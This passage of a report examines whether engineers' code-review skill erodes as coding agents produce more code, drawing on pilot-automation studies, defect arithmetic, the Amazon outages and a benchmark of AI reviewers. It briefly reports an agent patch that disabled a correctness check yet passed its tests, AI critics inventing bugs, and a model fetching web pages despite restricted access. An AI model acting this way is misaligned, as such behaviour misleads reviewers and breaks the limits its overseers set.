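| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Captains have many more hours than first officers on the same routes but make about as many landings, so the study's design helps to separate experience from recent practice. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice mattered significantly more than total hours or years since flight school. The main weakness is that the long-haul pilots flew a different aircraft, the much heavier Airbus A340. Airbus designed it to handle like the short-haul A320, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that the aircraft may explain part of the difference.

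An earlier study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, found that 7 of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits allowed in a licence test, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. Both groups had four simulator sessions a year, but the first officers' latest sessions had included manual flying, while the captains' had concentrated on decision-making. This difference in practice could account for some of the gap.

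These results look inconsistent with Casner and colleagues' finding that hand-flying was mostly intact because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while Ebbatson and Haslbeck's group measured how precisely pilots flew a demanding approach. An expert can become less precise without becoming unsafe on an ordinary day.

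Pilots are also poor judges of how much skill they have left. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reports that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate, and Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues note that these pilots had rated themselves more highly than they performed. Yet 77% of Ebbatson's pilots said that flying automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse. People may notice that a skill is slipping without knowing how far, which is a reason to be cautious about engineers' accounts of their own abilities, whether they report keeping their skills or losing them.

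### What investigators blamed

Three accidents show how hard it is to blame a crash on lost skill. Ebbatson recounts the clearest case, in which an Airbus A321 crew chose to fly a manual approach to Nottingham East Midlands airport in mild weather. They forgot to select a setting on the flight computer, so the flight director never prompted them to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. They had enough distance left to recover, but the pilot could not steady the approach and let the speed fall, and the tail struck the runway. British investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual flying as a significant contributing factor, but the trouble started with a mistake in operating the automation.

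Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust switched themselves off. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The false airspeed readings in Casner and colleagues' simulator led most of their pilots towards the same danger.

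The 2012 final report on Air France 447 by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, listed the loss of reliable airspeed readings, the crew's inappropriate control inputs and their failure to diagnose the stall among the causes. The contributing factors included the pilots' surprise and their lack of any training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. On the BEA's account, the crew had never formed this skill, because the autopilot normally flies the aircraft at that height and nobody had trained them to do it themselves. The report did not conclude that they had once had the skill and lost it through automation.

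In July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control, and the crew did not notice in time that the aircraft was slowing. In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of the airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It also cited fatigue, the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches, poor supervision by the instructor in the other seat, and the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

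Haslbeck and colleagues cite both disasters as evidence that a lack of recent practice and training left pilots with inadequate manual skills. The official findings are better evidence for a lack of training than for a lack of recent practice. At San Francisco, the crew's failure to watch the airspeed seems to reflect misplaced reliance on the automation at least as much as lost skill. Accident reports also leave out flights where a pilot took over from a failing system and landed safely, so they can't show how often skill has faded.

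Code review resembles the Asiana accident more than the Air France one. The Air France autopilot alerted the crew when it disconnected, whereas the Asiana crew believed a machine was holding their speed when it wasn't. A coding agent rarely signals that a task is beyond its ability. CodeStory's patch passed its tests, so the reviewer would have had to notice the fault without any alarm.

### What regulators did

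In January 2013, before the Asiana crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert about manual flying. The agency said flight data had shown an increase in manual handling errors, and that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly from trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The alert was advisory and left each airline to decide how much hand-flying was appropriate.

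The FAA's training rule of November 2013 went further by requiring airline pilots to practice recovering from stalls and flying by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings, the situation the Air France crew had failed to handle. In its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path, the FAA again advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand.

Older rules limit how long a pilot can go without practice. According to Casner and colleagues, US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly in good visibility without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments, which demands more thought. Airline pilots face stricter limits. Under the standard US rules, they must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, and a captain must pass a proficiency check at least once a year, with another check or a simulator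 course about halfway between those checks.

These rules set a minimum and do not keep pilots at their best. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's experiment averaged two to four landings a month, more than the US rule requires, yet flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues. Ebbatson's weaker pilots had passed their licence check just beforehand. A three-landing rule also does not maintain skill in navigation or in diagnosing a failed instrument, the skills that Casner and colleagues found most vulnerable.

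Software has no system comparable to pilot licensing and testing. Most countries let people write and review commercial code without a licence, and employers seldom check whether a senior engineer can still find a planted fault unaided. Because regulators and airlines test pilots regularly, researchers know far more about pilots' loss of skill than about engineers'.

### Comparing the two jobs

| Feature | Airline pilot | Engineer reviewing an agent's code | Who has it easier |
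|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Often seconds or minutes | Usually hours or days, but minutes during an outage | Engineer |
| Feedback after an error | Instruments show most deviations at once | A defect may stay hidden for months | Pilot |
| Undoing a mistake | Possible only with enough height and speed | A team can usually withdraw a release, but cannot recall leaked data | Engineer |
| How often the automation fails | Rarely | Often, at least with the agents that METR's maintainers judged | Depends on the task |
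| Licensing and recent practice | Licence, regular checks and a minimum number of recent landings | Usually none of these | Pilot |
| Simulators | Realistic, and part of routine training | No standard equivalent, though engineers can practice on a copy of the code | Pilot |
| Range of work the tool takes over | Steering, speed, navigation and fault warnings | Planning, writing, testing and explaining code | Pilot |
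| Amount one person supervises | One aircraft at a time | As many changes as arrive | Pilot |

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that code reviewers have more time than pilots. Much of the danger in handing control back to a pilot is that the pilot has to understand the situation while the aircraft is already in trouble. A reviewer who is unsure can run the code, read the surrounding files or ask a colleague. An engineer repairing a failed service in the middle of the night is in a position more like the pilot's. If an agent wrote the service and nobody on the team understands it, that comprehension debt would slow the repair when speed matters.

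Because an autopilot seldom fails, pilots have little reason to keep watching and few chances to practice taking over. Reviewers of agents' code have had good reason to keep watching and plenty of practice at stepping in, since METR's maintainers rejected so much of it. But as agents improve, the reviewers' job will become more like a pilot's.

Pilots get faster feedback than code reviewers. A pilot who lets the speed fall can see it on the dial and correct it within seconds, and that correction is practice. Reviewers may never hear about the defects they approved, although a team can later trace a defect to its reviewer because the codebase's history records who approved each change.

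The range of tasks a tool takes over may matter most for skill. Casner and colleagues' pilots kept much of the ability that the autopilot had replaced but struggled with the tasks that the flight management computer and the warning system had taken over. Coding agents are more like these two systems than like an autopilot, because besides typing the code, they work out what the change should be and often explain afterwards why it is correct. An engineer who accepts the explanation has delegated the diagnosis too. A pilot's tools also do the same limited jobs on every flight, whereas a new version of an agent can take over work that engineers were doing themselves a few months earlier.

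The lack of simulators is a smaller disadvantage for engineers than the table suggests. Airlines need expensive simulators because pilots can't safely practice stalls in an airliner full of passengers. Engineers can safely work on a copy of the actual codebase, so companies could test their reviewers at a much lower cost, though few appear to do so.

### Flying became safer anyway

The airlines' experience is also a strong argument against worrying. Automation spread through cockpits from the 1970s onwards, and flying became much safer over the same decades. Barnett and Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly a fortyfold improvement. If pilots lost skill during this period, the loss did not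 prevent the improvement. A company might reasonably accept some loss of skill among its engineers in exchange for a similar improvement in its software.

Automation can make flying safer even as pilots lose skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that airlines once had ten accidents per million flights. Automation prevents nearly all of them, but once in every 100,000 flights it hands control back to the pilots in difficult conditions, and they mishandle one in ten of those cases. That leaves one accident per million flights. If pilots then lose skill and mishandle two in ten, the rate doubles to two per million. Flying is still five times safer than it was, but lost skill causes half of the remaining accidents.

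This arithmetic depends on how rarely pilots have to step in. If the automation handed over one flight in 20, pilots who mishandled a tenth of those cases would crash 5,000 times per million flights, and losing skill would add another 5,000. The agents METR tested in 2024 and 2025 needed human correction far more often than one change in 20, although most of the problems were much less serious than a crash. The airline record therefore shows that supervisors can lose skill with little harm once automation is very reliable, but it provides little evidence about the years before then.

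Other things changed alongside automation. Engines became more dependable, new instruments warned crews about nearby terrain and other aircraft, airlines trained crews to work together better, and investigators published the causes of accidents so that the whole industry could respond. The overall trend doesn't show how much of the gain in safety came from the autopilot and the flight computer. Regulators also require manufacturers to show that a cockpit system is safe before it is used on passenger flights, whereas a company can start using a new version of a coding agent the day it is released.

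When airlines added flights, they needed more crews, and each crew still flew one aircraft at a time. Companies often adopt coding agents so that the same number of engineers can produce more code, as happened at Anthropic. Pilots' experience is evidence about lost skill and poor attention, but it isn't a close parallel to the same engineers having to read a growing number of changes.

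## Is software becoming less reliable as AI writes more of it?

If the same engineers have to check more code, and the extra code brings more defects than they can catch, users will see more failures. There is good evidence that at least one company now produces far more changes per engineer. The evidence on how many defects AI-written changes contain is mixed, and no published data link the volume or quality of the code to the number of failures users experience.

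### How more code can mean more failures

The number of escaped defects follows from the same three quantities as before:

escaped defects = changes × defects per change × (1 − catch rate)

Consider a hypothetical team that submits 100 changes a month with an average of 0.2 defects each, and whose reviewers catch 60% of the defects. Of the 20 defects submitted each month, reviewers miss 8. The team then adopts coding agents.

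| Situation | Changes | Defects per change | Catch rate | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 0.2 | 60% | 8 |
| Weaker review only | 100 | 0.2 | 50% | 10 |
| More changes only | 200 | 0.2 | 60% | 16 |
| More changes and weaker review | 200 | 0.2 | 50% | 20 |
| More changes and stronger review | 200 | 0.2 | 80% | 8 |
| More changes, weaker review, cleaner code | 200 | 0.08 | 50% | 8 |

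Most of the rise in escaped defects from 8 to 20 comes from the larger number of changes. Doubling the number of changes adds 8 escaped defects even if reviewers stay as good as they were, while the fall in the catch rate alone adds only 2. Together they add 12, because the lower catch rate applies to twice as many changes. A company that trained its reviewers back up to a 60% catch rate would still have twice as many escaped defects as it started with.

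To get back to 8 escaped defects, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the defects, halving the share they miss while reading twice as much. If they catch only half, agents would have to put 60% fewer defects into each change than the team used to. If agents only halved the number, to 0.1 per change, and reviewers still caught half, 10 defects would escape and users would be slightly worse off than before.

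A team that tracks failures per change would also see a much smaller problem than its users do. When total escaped defects rise from 8 to 20, defects per change rise only from 0.08 to 0.10. Customers who want the new features may think the extra bugs are worth it, but those who use only the old features face a higher risk of breakage for no benefit.

### More code for the same reviewers

Companies often announce what share of their new code AI writes, but the formula doesn't include that share. If agents wrote every line and a team still submitted 100 changes of the same size each month, its reviewers would have no more to read. The shares are also hard to compare. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) cites announcements by Microsoft, Meta and Google that AI generated roughly a third of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026)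 reports AI use in 17% of pull requests in more than 2,100 open-source repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects, but it counts only AI use that leaves a trace.

The share can also change quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. The company labelled almost none of its pull requests as AI-created before mid-2025 and about 90% by April 2026. The researchers don't know how the company decides which changes get the label.

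Their study is the best evidence on volume. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, and logs of who used the tools and how heavily. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

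The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI may not have caused the whole increase in output. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI raised output by about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools. Whatever the cause, reviewers have to deal with all of the extra code.

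The company as a whole received 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. If those shares fell over the same period in which the volume tripled, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a human reviewer's comment also rose, by about two-thirds, so reviewers may have done more careful reviewing in total than before.

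The typical reviewer left written comments on about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. This looks like overload, with each person doing a fixed amount of careful reviewing as the number of changes grew. Complacency, or cleaner code that needed fewer comments, could produce the same pattern. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* quotes a developer who described a team with 30 pull requests a day and six reviewers, which is five each per day if one person reviews each change.

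### Flat revert rates

He and colleagues also looked for signs that the company's software had got worse. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-created change than to open a new feature there. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out some harm to quality.

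A flat revert rate can hide a rise in defects. If 2 in every 100 changes are reverts and a company goes from 100 changes to 300, reverts rise from 2 to 6 while the rate stays the same. At this company, reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. A revert also happens only when somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best response. Agents make repairs easy to write, so engineers may now fix many faulty changes that they would once have reverted.

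The number of bug fixes per developer rose faster than the number of pull requests, by 2.6 times. Agents may be clearing a backlog of old bugs that nobody had time for, or the new code may need more fixing. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

Reverts might also stay flat while human review thins out because reviewers tend to raise more structural problems than bugs, and companies rarely revert a change for putting a function in the wrong place. If the reviewers at this company stopped catching that kind of defect, the result would be slower work years later. The AI reviewers the company introduced may also have caught some of what the human reviewers missed.

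This company is also an unusually favourable place to adopt AI. Developers' output rose by an estimated 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Banks, airlines and hospitals often run on much older code, so both the gains and the risks could differ there.

### Is the code itself worse?

Researchers can also compare the code directly, without waiting for it to fail. Most do this with static analysis, in which a program checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Most of the adopters began using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. After adoption, static-analysis warnings rose by 30%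 and code complexity by 42%. The projects also added three to five times as much code in the first month. That gain disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

Most of the increase came from the projects having more code. After adjustment for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though the code was still about 9% more complex than in similar projects. If warnings are a fair guide to defects, defects per line hardly changed while the amount of code grew. More complex code is also harder to review, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of defects even if they were as skilled and attentive as before.

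Many of these projects had little review to weaken, because half had three contributors or fewer, and at least a quarter had only one, or none that GitHub could identify. The researchers knew only that somebody had added a Cursor settings file, not how much the contributors used the tool.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares functions from open-source projects with versions that three AI models wrote from each function's written description. Static analysis found about 4,000 fewer defective samples from the models than from people in Python, but about 22,000 more in Java. The AI-written code contained more security vulnerabilities in both languages.

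*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extended the comparison to 787,562 pairs of functions and added C. The AI-written functions had about half as many lines and half as much branching as the human ones. In Python and Java they had more security problems, and more severe ones, than the human functions, but in C they had fewer severe memory errors. Whether AI writes worse code therefore depends on the language and the kind of defect.

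The AI models received only a short description, whereas the human functions came from working projects where people had often added special cases over the years. A short function may be elegant, or it may leave out error handling. Static analysis is bad at telling these apart because it has no information about which cases the function should handle. The patch that switched off SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates might well have passed static analysis without a warning.

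The models in both comparisons are also old. Improta and colleagues tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. Static analysis found defects in its code on about two-thirds of the tasks and security problems on about one-third. The researchers chose the tasks from those most likely to cause problems, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work.

These results and the rise in complexity among the Cursor projects can both be true because the two measurements are different. A project can become more complex overall when agents add many short functions, because each one has to work with the rest. Function-by-function comparisons also leave out duplication and misplaced code, which people notice only when they look at a whole system. In the survey of software professionals in Bangladesh, 68.6% agreed that AI-generated solutions may harm a system's architecture in the long run.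 Jahan and colleagues report that participants blamed missing project context and changes that nobody had asked for. Those are perceptions, and participants also said that AI had helped them improve old code.

### Can other people work with the code?

Borg and colleagues tested this more directly than anyone else. In the first phase of their experiment, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new developers each received one of those solutions at random and extended it without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. If AI had made the code much harder to understand or change, the developers extending it should have taken longer.

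The study found no significant difference in how long the second group took or in the quality of their work. The developers who had used AI in the first phase finished about 31% faster at the median. An earlier experiment by Bandi and colleagues showed that badly structured code can slow programmers by about a third, so this study would probably have detected an effect of that size from AI.

This is good evidence that using an AI assistant need not produce code that is harder to maintain, but it covers a narrower range of AI use than today's. The experiment took place in late 2024, when developers typically worked alongside an assistant and chose what to keep. Nobody handed a whole task to an agent and skimmed the result. The experiment also couldn't detect comprehension debt, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code, regardless of who had written it. Borg and colleagues recommend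 studying comprehension debt next, along with the risk that AI generates too much code.

### When the catch rate falls and nothing is wrong

The kind of defect matters as well as the number. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies published up to June 2026 and concluded that bugs are widespread in AI-written code. The studies most often reported functional bugs and stability bugs. This doesn't show that AI writes more bugs than people do, and the most commonly reported types may be the ones researchers looked for. The review also cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers that is more useful here. Respondents found syntax errors easy to fix but struggled to diagnose misunderstood instructions, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases.

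Agents that run their own tests should get rid of the easy mistakes first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team's changes contain 20 defects, 12 easy to spot and 8 hard. Reviewers catch all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, a catch rate of 60%. The team then switches to an agent that makes only 4 of the easy mistakes but all 8 of the hard ones. Reviewers now catch 4 of 12 defects, or 33%.

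The catch rate has almost halved, but the reviewers are as good as before and users still get 8 escaped defects. A company that measured only its catch rate could conclude that its senior engineers' judgment was getting worse, when the agent had just stopped making obvious mistakes. To avoid this, it would have to compare catch rates for the same kind of defect over time.

### Outages at Amazon

Google's DORA research programme, which surveys software professionals about how their teams deliver software, comes closer to measuring failures. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. In its 2025 report, 90% of respondents used AI at work. Greater use was now associated with faster delivery, but still with lower stability, meaning more releases that needed urgent repair and more unplanned work. The data are self-reported,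 and the teams that use AI most may differ in other ways, such as by releasing riskier products.

The most widely reported failures were at Amazon. In early March 2026 a software error took down its website and app for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. The Financial Times then reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had written in an internal email that the site's availability had "not been good recently". The newspaper also reported that a briefing for a meeting of engineers listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault had brought down a lot at once.

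The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, as a result, junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that Amazon also imposed a 90-day period of tighter controls on code.

Amazon disputed most of this. In a post on its website, it said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. Rogelberg (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the meeting was mandatory, while Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it was a routine weekly review.

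The Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing, and someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Whoever deleted it may have been hiding an embarrassing cause or correcting a false claim. Amazon sells AI coding tools and wants its own engineers to use them, so it has a reason to play down their part in the outages. But outsiders have no independent account of what caused each one.

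According to Amazon, the failure happened because an engineer trusted an AI tool's answer. Someone who knew the wiki was out of date might have stopped it. That kind of knowledge of a particular system seems to matter more to review than general experience does. But the reported approval rule covered code changes, so it would have prevented this incident only if the engineer had acted on the advice by submitting one.

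The reported rule would also have relied heavily on senior engineers' judgment. Suppose that eight junior and mid-level engineers each submit four AI-assisted changes a day and that two senior engineers share the approvals. At 20 minutes a change, each senior engineer would spend more than five hours a day reviewing. Without extra time for this, they would have to read faster, and the rule could reduce the share of defects they catch, which it was meant to increase. As The Decoder described it, the rule also didn't cover senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes.

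Staff cuts are another possible cause, separate from AI. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and several engineers told the Financial Times that they then faced more urgent incidents every day. Techzine reports that Amazon denies the cuts caused more disruptions. If the engineers are right, the remaining staff may have had too much to do, or those who left may have taken knowledge of the systems with them.

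Techzine also describes a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, after engineers let its Kiro coding tool make changes. Amazon says the incidents discussed at the March meeting were limited to its retail systems, so they and the outage should not be counted as one trend. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company revised its guidelines for software engineers in November 2026 to put results for customers ahead of how much engineers use AI. The change may reflect a worry about reliability or, equally, about wasted effort.

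### Why counting outages is misleading

Large systems also fail without AI. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) lists seven organisations that had major outages within five days in November 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration stopped every departure in the country for more than four hours, and Microsoft's email service was down for most of a day. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. Woodruff worries about unreviewed AI-written code but believes Microsoft, and argues that the old way of writing and reviewing software had already let these failures through.

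A defect can go months without causing an outage. Woodruff recounts that a fix Microsoft released in July contained a bug that could make its servers lock up under a certain kind of load, which didn't occur for more than three months. An outage in November can therefore result from a defect that reviewers missed in July. A company that adopted agents in July and compared its outages in June and August would learn almost nothing about the new code.

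Users also experience outages rather than defects, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose one escaped defect in 20 causes an outage. A team with 8 escaped defects a month and five-hour outages would expect two hours of downtime a month. So would a team with 20 escaped defects that repairs each outage in two hours. Companies can also limit the damage from a fault by releasing a change to a few users first. Amazon said in a statement quoted by Canadian Occupational Safety that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have.

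Review could therefore get worse without any rise in downtime if companies became better at containing failures. Downtime could also rise with no change in review if engineers took longer to repair code they didn't write.

### What incident records could show

None of this evidence separates the effects of eroded judgment from those of higher volume or weaker code. The study of the company with the output target covers volume and review, but the company's tools, workload and review process all changed together. The static-analysis comparisons did not measure how well anyone had reviewed the code. The maintainability experiment didn't involve reviewers, and Amazon hasn't published enough about its incidents to show who reviewed what. To separate these causes, a company would need to count the defects its reviewers caught as well as those they missed.

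| Per 100 changes | Caught in review | Escaped | Total defects | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% |
| Later, if review got weaker | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Later, if the code got worse | 15 | 10 | 25 | 60% |

In both later cases 10 defects escape, so users would notice no difference, but the company needs better reviewing in the first case and a better agent, or clearer instructions for it, in the second. The totals leave out defects that nobody has found yet, so the company would have to wait the same amount of time after each batch of changes before counting its defects. Given Microsoft's experience, six months looks like a sensible minimum.

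If the catch rate had fallen for defects of the same kind, the company would still need to know why. It could trace each escaped defect to the pull request that introduced it and compare that pull request with one in which a reviewer caught a similar defect. Comparing it with a harmless change instead would mix the author's mistakes with the reviewer's, because a busy month might produce hastier code as well as longer review queues.

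The company would record how many pull requests the reviewer had waiting, how long ago they last found a fault in that agent's work, how much code they still wrote by hand, and how much of the surrounding code people on the team had written. Each cause would leave a different pattern in these records.

| Cause | When defects would be most likely to escape |
|---|---|
| Too much code | When the reviewer has a long queue, with the same reviewer doing better on quiet days |
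| Reduced attention | After a long run of changes without a fault, with the reviewer doing better just after finding one |
| Lost skill | Even on quiet days, and in human-written code too, among reviewers who have delegated most of their coding for longest |
| Comprehension debt | In parts of the system that agents mostly wrote, even when the reviewer has plenty of time |

This would take a fairly small number of defects. Suppose that 30% of the caught defects had gone to a reviewer with a long queue, and that a long queue doubled the odds of missing a defect. The company would need about 140 escaped defects and 140 caught ones to detect the difference with conventional statistical confidence. At 8 escaped defects per 100 changes, about 1,750 changes would produce 140 escaped defects.

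The harder problem is that the causes tend to occur together. The engineers who delegate the most coding may also have the longest queues, and companies often send the most difficult changes to their best reviewers, who would then appear to miss more. A company could largely solve this by randomly assigning each pull request to someone qualified to review it, which some code-hosting platforms can do automatically. This would break the link between a reviewer's ability and the difficulty of the changes they receive, but it could not show what would have happened if the same person had kept writing code by hand, because engineers choose how much to delegate.

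## Can AI reviewers and automated tests replace the human check?

If something else could do the reviewing, a company might not need to find out whether its reviewers are overloaded, inattentive or out of practice, and engineers could lose skill without users seeing more failures. The argument's fifth and last premise is that nothing else catches the defects human reviewers miss, but AI reviewers improved enough during 2026 to make that doubtful for some kinds of defect.

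### Testing AI reviewers on known bugs

In October 2026 Yang and colleagues published CRBugBench, which tests whether AI reviewers can find known bugs in real code changes. Its 1,000 tasks come from 98 open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer spotted the bug and the author fixed it before merging. In the other half, developers found and fixed the bug after merging.

For the second half, the researchers looked for the change that introduced each bug by checking which earlier pull requests had last touched the lines its repair altered. They suspected the pull request behind the largest share of those lines. This method blames the wrong change if somebody has since reorganised the lines without altering what they do, so an AI model checked each match and rejected more than a third. The researchers also examined 40 of the bugs by hand, from both halves, and judged that 37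 were real defects that a reviewer could have found.

Each AI reviewer received a code change, its author's description, and the project's code as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted. It wasn't told that the change contained a bug. It listed the problems it found, most serious first, and three AI models voted on whether any of the top five matched the known bug.

Claude Opus 5, the best performer, caught 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7%. An Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those people found only afterwards.

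Opus 5 identified 64.2% of the bugs that had already got past the people responsible for the code. It did so from information available at the time, so most of those bugs could have been found. The figure doesn't show why people missed them. The reviewers may have been busy, careless or out of their depth, and some of the changes may have had no reviewer. The gap between the two figures also suggests that people and AI tend to find the same bugs hard. If they missed bugs independently, Opus 5 would have done about equally well on both halves, unless the bugs that surface after a merge are a different kind.

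Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%. For every 1,000 bugs, split evenly as in the benchmark, the results would be:

| Who reviews | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs that escape |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 500 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 719 | 281 |
| Both | 821 | 179 |

On these figures, Opus 5 does better than people alone, but a company that replaced its reviewers with it would let through 102 more bugs than one that kept both. The 500 in the first row reflects the researchers' choice to include equal numbers of bugs that people caught and missed, so it is not a measured catch rate. They found roughly equal numbers of each while collecting bugs, but they filtered the two kinds differently, and nobody can count undiscovered bugs. If human reviewers catch more than about 76% of the bugs that eventually come to light, replacing them with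 Opus 5 would let more bugs through.

### What the score leaves out

CRBugBench measures recall, the share of known bugs that a reviewer finds, but doesn't check whether the other items on the reviewer's list are correct. Opus 5 listed about six problems per change and Opus 4.6 about two, so Opus 5 had more chances to include the known bug. If only the first item on each list counts, Opus 5 found about 42% of the bugs and Opus 4.6 about 36%, so most of the five-month improvement came from items further down Opus 5's longer list. Some of the extra items may be real bugs that nobody has reported, but others may be false alarms. Every change in the benchmark contains a bug, so the results can't show how many problems the AI would report in a change that has none.

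False alarms take time to check. Suppose a team submits 100 changes a month containing 20 defects, and an AI reviewer lists six problems for every change. The team would have 600 items to check, of which about 14 would be the defects it most needs to find. At two minutes each, checking them would take 20 hours.

Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers raise false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites 2024 work by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented bugs. A person working with the AI invented fewer than the AI did alone. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered questions about AI review, 35% said its comments were inaccurate at least half the time, and 54%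 said it missed important issues at least half the time. These figures are based on developers' impressions, so they can't account for issues that everyone missed.

AI reviewers also did worse on private code. Yang and colleagues built 800 more tasks from two very large repositories at one company, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. About a fifth of the drop occurred because only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The company's code may also have depended on specialist knowledge that the models lacked.

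The models may also have had an unfair advantage on the open-source tasks, because some of the repairs were public and could have been in their training data. The researchers restricted internet access and found no cheating when they audited the runs, but the restriction can't have been complete, since Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages during one task. For a bank or an airline, the results on private code are probably the better guide.

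Even on open-source code, AI reviewers were weaker on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. Their odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required reading other files, running the program or knowing the project. The bug in the SymPy patch was one of the harder ones.

When the AI reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across six leading models, they opened that file in 95.6% of runs and raised some problem with it in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. Radiologists make the same kind of error when they look at a cancer and don't recognise it.

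Some reviewers also relied on what the author had written. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both said it worked as intended. In another, Opus 5 treated a faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Coding agents write fluent descriptions of their changes, so an AI reviewer that relies on those descriptions will be easiest to mislead when the agent has misunderstood the task.

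### People reviewing with an AI's help

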